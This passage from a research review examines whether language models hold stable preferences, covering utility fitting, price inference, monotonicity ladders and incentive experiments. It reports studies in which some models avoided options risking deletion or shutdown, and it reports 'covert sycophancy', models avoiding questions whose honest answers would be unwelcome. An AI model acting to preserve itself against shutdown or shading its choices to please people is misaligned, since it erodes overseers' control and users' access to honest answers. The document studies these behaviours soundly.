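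The answer format can also affect the preferences a model expresses. In a small experiment posted on an online forum, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between twelve tasks, including writing a poem, planning a terrorist attack and doing nothing. They answered either in free text or in a structured format that forced a choice. The format did not change which tasks ranked above or below "do nothing", but it substantially changed the strength of some preferences. In free text, the models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks, which left less information about how those tasks compared.

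The same experiment included sequences of two tasks. The rating of a sequence correlated imperfectly with the sum of the ratings of its parts. Haiku rated doing nothing below many single tasks but above sequences of those tasks. These ratings may be consistent, since someone can enjoy writing one poem but prefer a rest to writing two.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then to choose actions in dilemmas where the values conflict. When the abstract comparisons allowed "Equal Preference" or "Depends", every model gave one of those answers at least 48% of the time. When the researchers left these answers out of the rankings, the correlation between Llama 3.1 405B's abstract ranking and its ranking from the dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

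This suggests that the forced comparisons mixed some firm preferences with many answers that meant little, which supports critics of the forced-choice method in *Utility Engineering*. The remaining preferences predicted behaviour in the dilemmas fairly well, which the stored-ranking view explains more easily. But when the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, many models gave so many of them that too few definite choices remained to produce a reliable ranking, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

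The length of an answer can also affect which values we infer from it. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, gave models everyday dilemmas, such as whether someone should disclose her health status. They inferred each model's values from its short decisions, and separately from longer answers in which it had to give 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on the values it preferred most. The values inferred from short and long answers were only weakly correlated. The rankings from 5, 10 and 20 arguments often disagreed with each other too, although those from 10 and 20 were more alike. Training models to follow instructions and human preferences modestly improved the agreement.

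All of these models had fewer than 10 billion weights, so larger ones may be more consistent. The method could also have lowered the correlations. GPT-4o had to label each argument with values from a list of 301, and a writer may put an argument first because it is easier to explain. When OLMo 7B gave several long answers to the same dilemma, they agreed poorly with each other, so they could hardly have agreed well with its short answers.

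### Working out a price from choices

Economists can also estimate what something is worth to people without asking them for a price. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, applied this method to models acting as travel assistants. They created 240 choices between two hotel rooms that varied in price, view, floor, cancellation terms and other features, and told the model to decide for the user. They then fitted a random utility model that gave each feature a weight. The willingness to pay for a feature is:

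willingness to pay = utility added by the feature / utility lost per dollar of price

If a harbour view adds 0.6 to a room's utility and every extra 100 Hong Kong dollars subtracts 0.2, the view is worth HK$300.

This method worked best for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the fitted function scored 0.92 (1 is a perfect fit). GPT-4o scored 0.80 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.63. Gemini's choices implied that access to the hotel club was worth about HK$850, and Llama's implied about HK$1,870. An earlier study of hotel guests had put it at HK$437. The researchers didn't report prices for several smaller models because those models chose the first room too consistently or had implausible results.

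Swapping the order of the rooms changed the inferred value of a harbour view from HK$511 to HK$193 for Llama, and from HK$116 to HK$365 for GPT-4o. A researcher who used only one order could not have reliably told which of these two models valued the view more. Gemini's estimate barely changed, from HK$264 to HK$241. Paraphrasing also affected Llama most and Gemini least. Some variation is unavoidable because each estimate comes from only 240 choices.

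How a feature was described strongly affected all three models. The inferred value of club access roughly halved when the prompt no longer mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails. The value of the view nearly doubled for Gemini, and more than quadrupled for the other two, when the prompt added sunsets and the boats of famous people. These descriptions aren't equivalent, since breakfast is worth something, but a hotel could exploit the effect by describing an ordinary feature at length.

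Inferred prices can also become meaningless even when the choices make sense. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying for everything, Gemini's inferred value for club access rose to more than HK$92,000, because price had so little influence on its choices that the formula divided by a number close to zero. For a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, so the researchers couldn't estimate what any other feature was worth.

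*Cash or Comfort?* (2025) offered models various payments to accept an inconvenience, such as a longer wait, on a user's behalf, and inferred prices from which offers they accepted. With two exceptions, switching the prompt from English to another language raised the payment they required, in some cases about a hundredfold. Llama accepted between 1 and 10 euros in English but refused anything under 1,000 euros in Chinese. The pattern didn't clearly support one explanation the researchers considered, that models were guessing the local cost of living from the language.

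None of these studies compares the price a model names for a hotel room with the price its choices imply. That comparison would be the most direct way to repeat the gambling experiments. Llama 3.3 70B would be a good model to start with, because it failed the most price checks in Ford and colleagues' study and had the least stable inferred prices in Reusens and colleagues' study.

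## Making an option better and watching the choice

Researchers can also test for a stable ranking by improving one option and repeating the choice. If Alice prefers a plain kayak to a coffee mug, she should also prefer a better kayak to the same mug. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) applied this test to outcomes from *Utility Engineering*.

This is a test of transitivity, as long as Alice also prefers the better kayak to the plain one. It is harder to pass than the test in *Utility Engineering*, because the two kayaks are close enough in value for a small inconsistency to show.

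### Seven versions of each outcome

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a ladder of seven versions for each outcome, with the original in the middle, three worse versions below it and three better ones above. A kayak ladder might run from a leaky kayak to an excellent one. The versions had to differ in quality, not number, so a second kayak wouldn't count as an improvement. Ajayi and colleagues left out outcomes where it wasn't clear which direction was better, such as a 20% rise in the number of Hindus. Human reviewers found 35 ladders that needed revision.

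GPT-5.5 then judged 146 ladders. It compared every pair of rungs within a ladder in both orders, and the ladder passed if GPT-5.5 favoured the higher rung at least 95% of the time. It also ranked all seven rungs from a shuffled list, and this ranking had to match the ladder exactly. Finally, it checked whether each step up changed anything besides the intended quality. One hundred ladders passed all three checks.

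The researchers compared each rung with the same 30 statements about other outcomes. They asked each model about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, and recorded the win rate, the share of answers that favoured the rung. Each combination of a ladder and a comparison statement gave a curve of seven win rates, one per rung, for a total of 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes the main test, strict monotonicity, if the win rate never falls from one rung to the next.

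| Rung | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A curve that passes | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 75% | 90% |
| A curve that fails | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 45% | 75% | 90% |

The lower curve fails because the model chose the fifth rung less often than the fourth, by a single answer out of 20.

### The scores

Six models were tested both with and without reasoning (text that a model writes before it answers). The table also shows how many curves had a statistically significant upward trend. A curve can dip and still have such a trend.

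| Model | Strict monotonicity, reasoning off | Strict monotonicity, reasoning on | Upward trend, reasoning off | Upward trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
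| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning raised the strict score of every model except GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Across all 16 configurations, including four models that ran in only one mode, the average was 59.5%. GLM-4.5 Base, which was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant, scored lowest, at 10.1%.

Model size mattered less than *Utility Engineering* would suggest. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the larger standard GPT-5.4, both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly higher than the standard GPT-5.4 scored with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's output, may make the small model more coherent, but they didn't test this.

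### How serious the dips are

A curve has six steps and fails if any one of them is a dip. If a model had an independent 8% chance of a dip at each step, only 0.92⁶, or about 61%, of its curves would pass. The average score of 59.5% therefore doesn't mean that models get 40% of improvements wrong.

For models that answer without reasoning, random sampling can't explain many of the dips. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so the program always took the most probable token, and ten repeats of a question should have given the same answer nearly every time. A dip therefore usually means that the most probable letter switched away from the improved option.

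But the change in probability behind a dip may be tiny. If a model's probability of choosing the kayak falls from 51% to 49% when the options are in one order, the kayak's wins in that order fall from ten to none, and its overall win rate drops by 50 points. Ajayi and colleagues don't report how large the dips were, and even a large dip could come from a near tie. With open-weight models, researchers could read the probabilities of A and B directly, as Buchanan and Foster did with portfolios.

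Ajayi and colleagues also measured how closely each curve matched the nearest one that only rises or only falls, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.932. The failing curve in the example would score 0.997, so a high average is compatible with many small dips. But the score also depends on how much the curve varies overall. A curve at 100% on every rung except for 95% on the fourth would score only about 0.13, although it too differs from a perfect curve by one answer. We therefore can't infer the size of the dips from the average.

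Some dips may come from lasting mistakes about particular items. When Chawla and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 14B about the populations of 50 cities, its answers fitted a mixture of rankings. Denver ranked third in two of them and 41st in the one with the most weight. Sets of three cities that included Denver broke the random utility condition 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% for all sets. A model might similarly misjudge one rung of a ladder while treating the others consistently.

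The best evidence for an underlying order comes from a prediction test. For each ladder, Ajayi and colleagues fitted this formula to the model's choices on 80% of the pairs:

log-odds of choosing the rung = α + β(t − 4) + γ

Here t is the rung's number, β is the effect of moving up one rung, and γ depends on the comparison statement. They used the formula to predict choices on the remaining pairs. Their score was the chance that an answer favouring the rung had a higher predicted probability than an answer against it, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.918, and it fell to 0.664 when they shuffled the rung numbers. The shuffled score was still above 0.5 because some comparison statements are easier to beat than others. The rung number improved predictions by more than chance in 95% of the combinations of model and ladder.

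The formula is a simple random utility model in which every rung adds the same amount of utility. Its success shows that what we learn about a rung from some comparisons carries over to other comparisons. A single ranking therefore approximates these choices well, though the strict test shows that it isn't exact.

### Whether the ladders are fair to the models

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, and a model from the developer of GPT-5.4 chose which to keep, so the test could favor models with preferences similar to theirs. Claude Opus 4.6 did get the highest score, but GLM-4.5 Hybrid, run without reasoning, scored within a point of it. The GPT-5.4 models scored lower than both.

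Having each model compare two rungs directly is a better way to check whether it agrees with the ladders. The models favoured the higher rung in 90.8% to 99.4% of these comparisons. Without reasoning, the standard GPT-5.4 favoured the higher rung in every comparison on 70 of the 100 ladders, yet 58.7% of its curves failed. Even if every curve on the other 30 ladders failed, at least 41% of the curves on those 70 must have failed too. GPT-5.4 was therefore inconsistent with its own direct comparisons, not just with GPT-5.5's judgement of which options are better.

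The check that each step changed only the intended quality gave much weaker results. Nine ladders clearly passed, 22 failed, and the researchers kept the 115 with inconclusive results. For instance, a step meant to make a kayak better might also make it seem more expensive to store. But a model that prefers the higher rung for any reason should still choose it over the mug more often, which makes this problem less serious. The audit probably made the models look more consistent than they would on harder material, because it removed the ladders whose order was least obvious to GPT-5.5.

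### What the gain from reasoning means

A flat curve passes the strict monotonicity test, and this weakness affects the comparison between the two modes. A model that always answered A would have a win rate of 50% on every rung and get a perfect score. A model that preferred every version of the kayak to the mug would also get a perfect score. The second model is consistent, but its curve doesn't show how it ranks the kayaks.

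With reasoning on, 80.1% of Claude Opus 4.6's curves passed but only 58.0% had a significant upward trend, so at least 22% passed without one. Reasoning made upward trends less common in all six models, including the five whose strict scores rose. Part of the gain in strict scores could therefore come from more decisive answers that flatten the curves.

For GPT-5.4 Nano, curves without a significant upward trend can't account for the whole increase in the pass rate when reasoning is on. At least 35% of its curves both passed and had a significant upward trend with reasoning on, while only 25.3% passed with reasoning off. We can't tell from the published figures whether the other models improved in the same way.

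More decisive answers aren't always more consistent. When Buchanan and Foster let four small models reason before choosing between portfolios, the models' choices generally became more deterministic, but the effect of an option's position grew. On a scale where 0 means no effect, it rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B. For Qwen 3 8B, it changed from 0.31 to −1.14, so the favoured position switched.

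Ajayi and colleagues think that reasoning gives a model better access to values it already has. They argue that if reasoning constructed coherence, it should help most where coherence is lacking, but the gains were smallest on the subjects where models were least coherent. With reasoning, the average score rose from 38% to 39% for personal freedom and from 68% to 89% for life and species.

This argument is weak. A model may construct a consistent answer more easily about saving a species than about religion, where its training text contains more disagreement. The argument also rests on only three ladders on personal freedom, four on life and species, and one on religion. And when we compare the three GPT-5.4 models instead of subjects, the least coherent model gained the most.

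*Sparks of Rationality* tested models on four axioms of expected utility theory, including completeness and transitivity. It asked each completeness question with the options in both orders, and counted a violation if the model changed its choice or said it couldn't compare them. The axioms held more often for models that reasoned. With no special instructions, Qwen3 4B mostly chose the option with the higher expected value when offered a gamble or a sure amount.

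But when prompted to act afraid, Qwen3 4B almost never gambled, even at favourable odds, and its score on the axioms fell only modestly. The model could therefore give fairly consistent answers based on an attitude that the prompt had just supplied, as the constructed-preference view would predict. The result doesn't settle the matter, because the model might have played a frightened character consistently while its underlying preferences about gambling stayed the same.

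Reasoning didn't make every choice sensible either. The longer the delay before a larger payment, the less extra money it took for Qwen3 4B to choose that payment. The larger Qwen3 8B showed the normal pattern, in which longer delays require more extra money.

We also can't tell from a model's reasoning alone whether it retrieved a ranking or constructed one. When offered a choice between 20 and 30 dollars, Qwen3 4B reasoned at length that it couldn't receive money and should answer "Indifferent", but then chose the 30 dollars.

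An experiment could separate the two explanations by having the model consider the same reasons for the kayak and the mug, but start with the kayak in some trials and the mug in others, much as in the experiments on query theory. If reasoning retrieves a ranking, the curves for both orders should cross 50% at about the same rung. If it constructs one, they might cross at different rungs, much as the two groups in the noise experiment started from different prices. The curves could rise smoothly in either case, so we can't decide between the explanations from smoothness alone.

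*Utility Engineering* found that reasoning brought the exchange rates between lives much closer to 1. This counts against the idea that reasoning just recovers the ranking behind quick answers, because reasoning must have changed some of the values. However, it could have done so by retrieving a different stored judgement.

### Training for consistency

Developers might be able to train a model to be consistent whether or not it starts with a ranking. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes generating artificial choice problems and measuring how much a model's answers contradict each other, which doesn't require deciding which answers are correct. Developers could then use this measure to evaluate the model or as a penalty in training.

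Suppose Alice has 10 dollars a day for fruit. On Monday, apples cost 1 dollar and bananas cost 2, and she buys two apples and four bananas. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys four apples and two bananas. On each day she could have bought the other day's basket for 8 dollars, so Monday's choice suggests she prefers Monday's basket and Tuesday's choice suggests the opposite. The contradiction disappears only if we ignore any basket that costs at least 80% of her budget, so her consistency score is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.2.

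The economist Sydney Afriat proved that if a set of such choices contains no contradictions, including ones that involve several baskets, then some utility function explains them all. The theorem covers only the choices in that set, so a new wording could still produce a contradiction. Andrews would count contradictions between paraphrases as failures, but would test consistency only within a fixed role, such as an investor or a shopper, so a model could pass and still have different preferences in each role.

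Some models do well on easy versions of the test. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 had average scores above 0.997 in a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues. That study used only two goods and fairly few budgets, so there were fewer chances for choices to contradict each other.

Andrews doesn't train a model, and most of the training studies he cites are about beliefs. A model that gives both rain and no rain a 60% chance is inconsistent. If it bet at those odds, it would pay $1.20 for two tickets that together always return $1. Kim and colleagues reduced a related inconsistency by training models on a measure of it. Chandak and colleagues trained models to forecast events, and the models' forecasts contradicted each other less afterward, although the training didn't target consistency.

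There is less evidence about preferences. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow a utility function, and it applied the function to new portfolios, but they had chosen the function for it. A model trained only with a penalty for contradictions could settle on any consistent rule. For example, it would earn a perfect score by spending half of every budget on each good, whatever the goods were. Andrews accepts that a consistent model can have terrible goals, so he wants to use the penalty alongside other training methods.

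If such training worked, the model would have a stable ranking afterwards, but we couldn't conclude that it had one before. The same problem arose with the markets that penalised people for preference reversals. To investigate, developers could train several copies of a model for consistency alone, each on different artificial problems. If the copies then ranked new options the same way, the original weights probably favoured that ranking already. If each copy ranked them differently, the training probably created the rankings.

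## Choices that lead to real work or costs

In most of the experiments so far, the answer had no consequences, whether a model was choosing a kayak or GPT-4o was comparing outcomes for patients. A model could answer such questions consistently and then behave as if it had no preference. Several researchers have therefore attached a consequence to the answer, such as a prize, a task to carry out or a cost.

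### Writing for a preferred cause

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tests whether models write better when good writing would bring about an outcome they prefer. The study used seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were saving people of various religions, people from various countries or animals of various species, and adopting various policies.

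They first fitted a Thurstonian model to each language model's forced choices about each kind of outcome, as in *Utility Engineering*. The 28 fitted functions predicted choices left out of the fitting with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889. Some of these choices were easy to predict. In the rankings for religions, every model's top three outcomes each saved 1,000 people and its bottom three each saved one, so always picking the outcome that saves more lives would predict many choices correctly. But the functions also predicted 92.1% of choices between policies, where the options don't differ in quantity.

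Before offering these outcomes as incentives, the researchers had to find tasks that a model could do better if the prompt gave it a reason to. Urging models to do their best didn't raise their scores on standard tests of maths, science and coding, but it did improve their persuasive essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese.

In the test of effort, each prompt described a competition and said that if the model's text won, a sponsor would fund a healthcare project at a children's hospital. One version also ended with an appeal to make the greatest possible effort. Three other language models judged pairs of texts without seeing what the sponsor had promised. Excluding ties, the text written after the appeal won 76.8% of the time, and the improvement was significant in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Calling the model "world-class" instead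 of "skilled" had a smaller effect. Those texts won 61.2% of the time, and the improvement was significant in 10 combinations.

For the main test, Zhou and Ackerman removed the appeal and varied what the sponsor would fund. One outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking and the other from the bottom third. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, might write one essay to save 60 people from Kenya and another on the same topic to save one person from Russia. Across 8,400 such pairs, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations showed a significant improvement.

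The results for single combinations are weak evidence by themselves. More than half of the pairs were ties, which left about 138 decided comparisons per combination. After correcting for 28 tests, the preferred side would have needed to win roughly 64% of those comparisons for a significant result. The overall figure is more informative because it makes an average advantage of more than about four percentage points unlikely. By comparison, the appeal to try harder produced an advantage of nearly 27 points.

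The appeal produced better texts than the hospital prompt alone, so the models had room to improve. Preferred outcomes did not improve the texts, which won only 48.6% of comparisons with those from the hospital prompt alone. Letting the models reason before writing their essays also made no difference.

Larger gaps in fitted utility didn't reliably lead to larger differences in quality, but the 10% of pairs with the largest gaps had the highest win rate, 57.3%. In an online discussion of the study, one of the researchers attributed this to the policies, saying that models seemed to write worse for proposals they ranked low. If so, preferences affected the writing in a small part of the data.

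A reader in the same discussion suggested that the models could tell the sponsor was fictional. The researcher replied that the models' reasoning seldom expressed doubt that the sponsor was real, and that harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt did affect their writing. When winning would fund something harmful, such as research into bioweapons targeting particular ethnic groups, the models sometimes refused to write. When they did write, their texts won 40.5% of comparisons with texts written for a competition with no sponsor.

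So the models can respond to what a prize would pay for. But the fitted rankings didn't include the harmful outcomes, so we can't tell whether the models wrote worse because they ranked these outcomes low or because of a separate response they learned in safety training.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices aren't evidence that the preferences work as incentives or affect behaviour elsewhere. They also describe an earlier study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

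### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, measured choices instead of effort. They offered 20 models pairs of tasks, and each model had to name one and then start work on it. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In one experiment, models chose between a short and a long version of the same task, such as converting 5 or 10 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Three kinds of task were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). Models usually chose the short version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, even when both required about the same amount of text. A general dislike of long answers wouldn't produce this difference.

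The difference tended to be larger in more capable models. Its correlation with a general index of capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. Among the nine that don't, the correlation was 0.58, which could be due to chance with so few models.

In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Of the 200 questions, 180 came from Quora and covered nine categories, including troubleshooting and relationship advice. The other 20 were "leisure" questions, such as what is so special about fungi. To create them, the researchers let models write about anything they chose, then had a model invent questions that could have led to those texts.

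Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to all the others. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite categories was typically more than 600 Elo points, so it would choose a question from the favourite category over one from the least favourite about 97% of the time. Explanations of concepts and troubleshooting also ranked high, while product recommendations and ethical judgements ranked low. The label "leisure" may overstate what these choices show, since a model may choose a question simply because the answer resembles text it already tends to write.

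Wang and colleagues also estimated how 15 features affected a question's score across a larger set of questions. A question scored 310 points lower if the asker was likely to find an honest answer unwelcome, which means the models would choose an otherwise similar question over it about 86% of the time. Explicit obscenity lowered the score by 463 points, while the potential for a very helpful answer raised it by 204. The researchers call the avoidance of unwelcome answers "covert sycophancy". But the models themselves labelled the questions and agreed only moderately on the labels, and a feature not among the 15 could explain part of the effect.

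The remaining experiment used 180 work tasks from OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, covering nine sectors of the economy. Models tended to favour professional, scientific and technical work and to avoid real estate. They agreed less about sectors (median correlation between models of 0.53) than about types of question (0.79). The researchers stopped each answer after 300 tokens to save money, but the models did not know this when they chose.

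They describe these choices as revealed preferences because the model has to do what it picks. The experiments don't show whether that requirement affected the choices, since no model was given the same pairs without having to do the work. The nearest comparison is Anthropic's test of Claude Mythos Preview, where the ranking of tasks stayed broadly similar when the model no longer had to complete its choice. If that holds for other models, a model's hypothetical choices are a reasonable guide to which tasks it will take on.

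### Whether more capable models choose more coherently

Wang and colleagues also report that coherence rises with capability, as *Utility Engineering* did. They measure coherence by how rarely a model's choices among three options form a cycle. For the questions, more capable models had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67) and stronger preferences (a correlation of 0.51).

Some of the cycles came from position effects. When two work tasks were equally attractive, the odds of Llama 3.3 70B choosing the first option were about 257 to 1. Leaving out models with strong position effects weakened the correlation for questions to −0.60. For work tasks it was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

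The researchers prefer the results with all 20 models, because choices that form a cycle are incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable if the goal is to predict what a model will choose. But a model can have a stable ranking of tasks and still choose in cycles if it also strongly favours whichever task comes first. The results without the biased models are therefore better evidence about whether the ranking itself becomes more coherent.

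Stronger preferences alone can also reduce cycles. Suppose a model has a fixed ranking and picks the better of any two options 60% of the time. If it answers once about each pair, 24% of sets of three options will form a cycle. If it picks the better option 95% of the time, fewer than 5% will. The rise in coherence may therefore be largely the same result as the rise in strength, and neither requires the more capable models to have a better-ordered ranking.

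### When the preferred option costs something

A model might pick a favourite task when nothing else is at stake but abandon it for a small reward. Tagliabue and Dung tested this with three Claude models in a simple virtual building (*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, 2025).

They first asked each model what it would like to talk about and noted its most common answers. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often mentioned consciousness. The model then toured four rooms of letters from users. One room had letters about its favourite topics, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism of the model. After the tour, the model chose where to go and answered every letter it opened.

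In some sessions, entering a room began to cost coins after the model had read four letters. The room with its favourite topics cost 20 coins and the room with criticism cost 2. In other sessions, the model earned coins for entering any room instead, with 20 for the criticism room and 2 for the favourite-topics room. The table shows the average share of letters read in the favourite-topics room. A model with no preference would read about 25% of its letters there.

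| Model | No coins | Favourite room costs most | Favourite room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42.0% | 36.4% | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.7% | 27.7% | 24.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.0% | 27% | 19% |

Opus 4's and Sonnet 4's stated interests predicted where they went when there were no coins. In the other sessions, Opus 4 kept some of this preference, but Sonnet 4 lost nearly all of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also named favourite topics but hardly favoured them, even when every room was free. Each figure is an average over only ten sessions, and individual sessions varied a lot. Without coins, Sonnet 4's share ranged from 31% to 77%.

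Sonnet 4's change could be a sensible trade-off, like someone who prefers novels reading contracts for money. But the researchers never said what the coins were for, and the models could spend them only on entry. When rewards were offered, Claude 3.7 Sonnet collected 1,150 coins on average, largely by walking in and out of the room that paid most. To explain this with a utility function, we would have to assume the model values coins for their own sake. It may instead have taken the coins as a sign of what it was supposed to do.

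The costs were also too small to test how much a model would sacrifice. Each model began with 200 coins and could read several letters after paying once. Some models misunderstood this, and Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty left.

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, varied the size of the penalty more systematically. They told eight models to score as many points as possible by choosing 1, 2 or 3, and each number earned that many points. In five versions, choosing 3 also brought a penalty, which was either less computing power, restricted abilities, human oversight, shutdown or a chance of deletion. In a sixth version there was no penalty, but choosing 2 earned the model some free time.

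The researchers described the size of the penalty or reward on a scale from 0 (none) to 10. They asked each question 50 times at each of the 11 levels. If a model weighs points against deletion, it should choose 3 less often as deletion becomes more likely.

In 23 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario (47.9%), the probability of choosing 3 changed significantly with the level. Some of these changes were very small. For example, GPT-5 counts as sensitive to a loss of computing power, but how often it made the main choice varied by only six percentage points across all 11 levels.

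Mikaelson and colleagues therefore also required a large change that went in one direction. Only five combinations (10.4%) met this standard. In one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose 3 when the chance of deletion was 40% or lower and never did when it was 50% or higher. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the extra point whenever there was any chance of deletion, but always chose 3 in the shutdown scenario, however long the shutdown.

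The stricter standard probably misses some real trade-offs. GPT-4o's choices changed by 90 percentage points as restrictions on its abilities grew, but the standard excluded them because the change wasn't perfectly steady. If a model really chooses an option half the time, its share in 50 answers will typically be off by about seven percentage points, so we should expect an occasional step in the wrong direction.

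The models may still have had preferences in the 26 combinations where the researchers found no trade-off. Gemini 1.5 Pro's choices did not vary with the level in any scenario, but the prompt told the models to maximise points, and a model that always follows this instruction may be consistent. The penalties were also only descriptions, since the researchers could not delete a commercial model or give it free time.

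They then tested whether models avoided penalties only to protect their future scores, by telling the models that this was the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed, which counts against that explanation. GPT-5's response to restricted abilities was no longer statistically significant, which they interpret as partial support for the explanation. But the estimated effect shrank only from −0.20 to −0.16, and they collected a fifth as many answers, so the loss of significance could be due to the smaller sample.

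### What a choice can tell us about effort

These experiments can disagree without contradicting one another, because they measured different things.

| Experiment | What the researchers measured | What followed from the answer | What they varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing competition | Quality of the text | A promised donation if the text won | The outcome a donation would fund |
| Pairs of tasks | Choice of task | The model started the task | The tasks on offer |
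| Rooms of letters | Choice of letters | The model answered them, and sometimes paid or earned coins | Prices and rewards |
| Points game | Choice of number | Points and penalties that existed only in the prompt | Size of the penalty or reward |

Only the writing competition measured effort, and the models in it could not choose the outcome. A translator who prefers a hospital to a bank as a client might pick the hospital every time if she could take only one job, but still translate equally well for both if she took both.

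How hard someone works for a result also depends on how burdensome they find the work. Suppose Alice can raise her chance of winning a competition from 50% to 60% by working harder. The extra work gains her 10 on average if she values the prize at 100, and 1 if she values it at 10. If the burden of the extra work is 5 on the same scale, she will work harder only for the prize she values at 100. If the burden is 0, she will work harder for both prizes, and if it is 20, she won't for either. Equal effort therefore doesn't show that she values the prizes equally.

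The appeal did improve the models' texts, but it was an instruction, and models are trained to follow instructions. A promised donation comes with no request for a longer report or a more careful translation. The models may set the quality of their work mainly by what the user seems to want, and use their ranking of outcomes only when asked to choose.

This is compatible with a stable disposition to choose some outcomes over others, but it counts against a stronger claim in *Utility Engineering*, that models increasingly use their utilities to guide their decisions. If one utility function governed everything a model does, we would expect the prospect of saving 1,000 people to improve its writing at least slightly, but the texts written for that prize were no better than those written for no prize.

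A stable choice of tasks is also limited evidence for a general utility function. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the 20 models in the task experiments, where nearly every model put leisure questions first. In the points game, the amount of free time offered had no effect on Sonnet 4.5's choices. The two kinds of leisure differ, and the model was told to maximise points in the game. But a utility for "leisure" fitted to the task choices wouldn't have predicted the model's choices in the game.

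Tagliabue and Dung found a clearer failure when they gave models a 42-item wellbeing questionnaire covering topics such as autonomy and purpose in life. The questionnaire measures how a model describes itself, not what it prefers, but it separates consistency within one format from consistency across formats. Total scores can range from 42 to 294. Over 20 repetitions, Claude Opus 4 averaged 178 with the plain prompt and 204 when it had to answer in a code block. Three other irrelevant additions, including a request to put a flower emoji after every word, also raised its average, as did an instruction to dislike cats. Those averages were between 194 and 199. Within each version, the totals typically varied by only about four or five points.

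## Whether the choices can be predicted without a utility function

Many of the choices in other experiments, like Claude Opus 4's questionnaire scores, are consistent within one version of a prompt but differ between versions. If researchers have to fit a new utility function whenever the prompt changes, they may be able to predict the choices just as well without one, which would make the function unnecessary for prediction.

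### One choice in two contexts

Suppose a language model chooses a train over a flight 80% of the time when it writes a travel blog, but 35% of the time when it plans a business trip. We can describe these choices with four kinds of statistical model.

One utility function plus noise gives the train the same advantage or disadvantage in both contexts, so it predicts that the train will be chosen at the same rate in each. Its best prediction is 57.5%, which misses each rate by 22.5 percentage points. Letting the noise differ between contexts doesn't solve the problem, because extra noise moves a rate towards 50%. It could turn 80% into 60% but not into 35%.

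Another option is to keep the single utility function and add a framing term, a bonus for options that the context favours. Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025), in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, developed such a model for shoppers who see labels like "best seller". A product's utility is u(x) without a label and u(x) + v(x) with one, where v(x) is never negative. If the train's utility is 0.62 logits below the flight's, the language model would choose the train 35% of the time. If the travel blog adds a bonus of 2.0 to the train, that rate would rise to 80%.

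We could also fit a separate utility function for each context. The train's utility would be 1.39 higher than the flight's for the blog and 0.62 lower for the business trip.

The remaining model scores each option on a few attributes and weights them according to the context, much like contingent weighting in the gambling experiments. Say the train scores 3 for scenery and 1 for speed, while the flight scores 1 and 3. If the weights for the blog are 1.0 for scenery and 0.3 for speed, the train gets 3.3 and the flight 1.9, so the model picks the train about 80% of the time. If the weights for the business trip are 0.5 and 0.8, the train gets 2.3 and the flight 2.9, and the rate falls to about 35%.

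All three models that allow context to matter can fit both rates. With only two rates to fit, this doesn't help us choose between them.

### What an average can hide

A defender of the single utility function could reply that 57.5% still measures a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this defence for human raters' constructed preferences, but not for non-attitudes or for measurement artefacts, which come from a problem with the question or with how the rater handled it.

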